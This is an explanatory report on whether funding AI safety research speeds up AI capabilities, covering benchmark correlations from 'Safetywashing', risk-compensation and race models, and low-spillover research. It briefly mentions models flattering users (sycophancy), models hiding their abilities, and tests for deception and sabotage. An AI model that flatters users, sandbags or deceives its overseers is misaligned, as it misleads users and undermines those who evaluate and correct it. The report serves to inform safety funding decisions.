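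OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept some back for independent checks. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. He also admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them, some of whom hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

A lab can benefit from a private test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between two training methods. Safety donors did not pay for these problems, but they had helped fund the organisation that knew how to commission them. OpenAI could probably have hired mathematicians itself, so the grants may only have saved it some time. In return, forecasters and governments got a much harder test for measuring AI progress. The secrecy may have done more harm, because an organisation that tracks AI companies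 needs people to trust its independence.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety test, a donor who funds progress on that test may unknowingly be funding capabilities work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how common such tests are. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen capability tests, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

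| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving conversational answers that people would like | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting one automated method of getting around safeguards | TAP | −43% |
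| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can use such tests to present capability gains as safety progress, and that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications.

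These figures suggest that bigger models will improve on the first four topics anyway, so a grant may add little. They don't show that work on those topics speeds up AI. The topics with negative correlations look more promising to fund because models tend to do worse on them as they become more capable. *Sycophancy* followed almost the same pattern in models that had not yet been through chat training, so RLHF can't be the only cause of flattery. But a test with a low or negative correlation may still not measure anything important.

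Follow-up studies broadly agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. In one popular bias test, for example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may get it wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception, measuring something separate from capability. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

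The way a test is scored also affects how closely its results track general knowledge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examined tests for AI agents, including one in which a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did. The test's main score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the main score. The second correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so small studies of this kind can be badly misleading.

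Safety training seems to make models safer in ways that increasing their size alone does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerabilities substantially more than general improvement would predict.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which competing AI companies trade safety against performance. When a breakthrough makes AI safer, companies can keep the same performance at lower risk or accept more risk to get ahead of their rivals. Competition pushes them toward the second option, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

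A simpler example with one lab shows how the total risk can even rise. Suppose that a lab's current business is worth 80 and that building more powerful AI adds *c* to this. The chance of a disaster that destroys everything is *c*/*s*, where *s* measures how good the available safety methods are. The lab chooses *c* to maximise

*(80 + c) × (1 − c/s)*

so it chooses *c* = (*s* − 80)/2. In the last column of the table, the technology limits *c* to 60.

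| Quality of safety methods (*s*) | Risk if the lab always chose *c* = 10 | *c* the lab actually chooses | Actual risk | Risk if *c* can't exceed 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 5% | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 160 | 40% | 15% |
| 800 | 1.25% | 360 | 45% | 7.5% |

Doubling the quality of safety methods from 100 to 200 would halve the risk if the lab changed nothing else. But the lab responds by building much more powerful AI, and the risk triples. It holds back at first because it has a good business to lose, but better safety methods make it willing to risk that business. If it had no business to lose, it would take a 50 per cent risk however good its safety methods were.

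The last column shows a case where the result doesn't hold. Once the lab is building the most powerful AI it can, it can't respond to better safety methods by building something more powerful, so each improvement reduces the risk. A law that capped *c* would have the same effect. The result also depends on the lab noticing that its methods have improved and bearing enough of the damage from a disaster to care. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in its model this requires both a safety method that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. It is less dismissive of the milder result, in which competition cancels the safety gain and the risk stays the same.

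Whether risk compensation matters today depends on how much AI companies are holding back. A reply to *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 post about the theory, argued that companies weren't showing "meaningful restraint", so safety work would simply reduce risk. That is less true now that OpenAI has paused some training and accepted slower research for safety reasons. If companies hold back more as AI gets more dangerous, better safety methods will give them more room to speed up again.

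In other models, safety research encourages restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face no risk of disaster as long as their AI stays within what safety research can handle. Faster safety research makes staying within that limit more attractive, because the companies can still grow quickly.

Suppose the companies discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. If both race, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year, but each year brings a 3 per cent risk of a disaster that ends the business. Racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + 0.03), or 12.5 years of current profits. Staying within the limit avoids that risk but ties growth to the pace of safety research. If safety research moves at a fifth of racing speed, profits grow by 1 per cent a year and restraint is worth 11.1 years of current profits. At three-fifths of racing speed, they grow by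 3 per cent and it is worth 14.3 years. Faster safety research therefore makes joint restraint worth more than racing, although one company might still try to gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research can't rule out a race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) suggests that safety work reduces risk during a race, but less than slowing down does. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs that spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Requiring them to spend 25 per cent cuts the risk to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on capabilities research cuts it to 4.1 per cent.

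These models reach different results because they make different assumptions about what companies can choose and what they stand to lose. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of another race model, cautions against relying too much on any one model, including its own. Such models are more useful for showing a donor what to look for, such as whether companies are holding back, than for estimating the effect of a grant.

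### Do careful labs fall behind?

Another argument, made in 2026, is that safety research can put the most careless lab in the lead. Without laws to require safety methods that slow development, only careful labs adopt them, and the careless labs pull ahead. Better models attract investment and help with AI research, so the lead grows until a careless lab is the first to build dangerous AI. On this view, donors should move money from technical research to policy.

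The argument assumes that safety methods have a cost. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls this cost a "safety tax", because money a developer spends on safety can't be spent on performance. But RLHF improved the product, so careless labs had good reason to adopt it too. Adoption is most likely to be uneven for methods that make a model slower, more expensive or less willing to do what customers ask.

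Safety measures can slow a lab only modestly. OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power. If a lab must take this from its research and its computing power doubles every six months, it falls about seven weeks behind. That delay could decide a close race, but it happens only once unless it also loses the lab customers or investors. Anthropic has a reputation for caution but still reached the frontier and went public. Being careful may even have helped it sell to businesses and recruit staff. This is only one company, though, and its caution may have slowed its growth.

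Careless labs also do not necessarily speed up when a careful one slows down. In Gan's model, if one lab holds back, its rivals slow down a little too, although far less than they would under a common rule. Careful labs may become careless when they start to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing the part of AI developers turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. If real companies behave this way, a burdensome safety method could lose its only users when the race is closest.

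Finally, labs do sometimes adopt safety methods that no law requires. OpenAI adopted expensive monitoring without a new law requiring it, but only after an accident, the Hugging Face break-in. The argument that labs will leave optional methods unused is therefore strongest for expensive methods against dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Even then, it supports funding policy work alongside research more than it supports cutting research, because a law can't require a safety method that nobody has invented.

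### Research with smaller spillovers

The evidence suggests that some kinds of safety work are less likely to speed up AI than others, though this is a judgement, as nobody has measured the spillovers of particular grants. Research on removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons should do little to speed up AI, because few customers want that knowledge and more capable models tend to have more of it. Developers learn little about making a model smarter from tests that look for deception or sabotage. Inspections of labs and work on verifying treaties are also unlikely to improve a product.

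Methods that make models more obedient, more accurate or better at long tasks have the largest spillovers, as do tests of general ability. They may still be worth funding, but companies would probably pay for many of them anyway, which would reduce both the good and the harm a grant does. Interpretability falls somewhere in between, since most of its findings have no obvious commercial use but a few could help developers design better models.

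Even safety work with no commercial use can make a developer more confident about releasing a model, for example by providing a new safeguard. A funder can limit this effect by also supporting methods that reveal danger. A test that catches a model hiding its abilities, for instance, gives the developer a reason to wait.

Some funders have screened grants for spillovers into capabilities. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation launched a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with support from Open Philanthropy. It excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better general performance. But screening is not universal. Open Philanthropy didn't discuss the danger of speeding up AI in its published case for its OpenAI grant. One project in the UK's Alignment Project is testing whether a technical change makes training faster. No major AI safety funder seems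 to publish an estimate of its grants' spillovers.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability, and a funder could easily make this a condition of a grant. A funder could also ask applicants what a company would gain from their results, and whether they would share sensitive findings privately before publishing them. But rejecting everything useful to a company would be a mistake, because companies have little reason to adopt a safety method that doesn't benefit them unless the law requires it.
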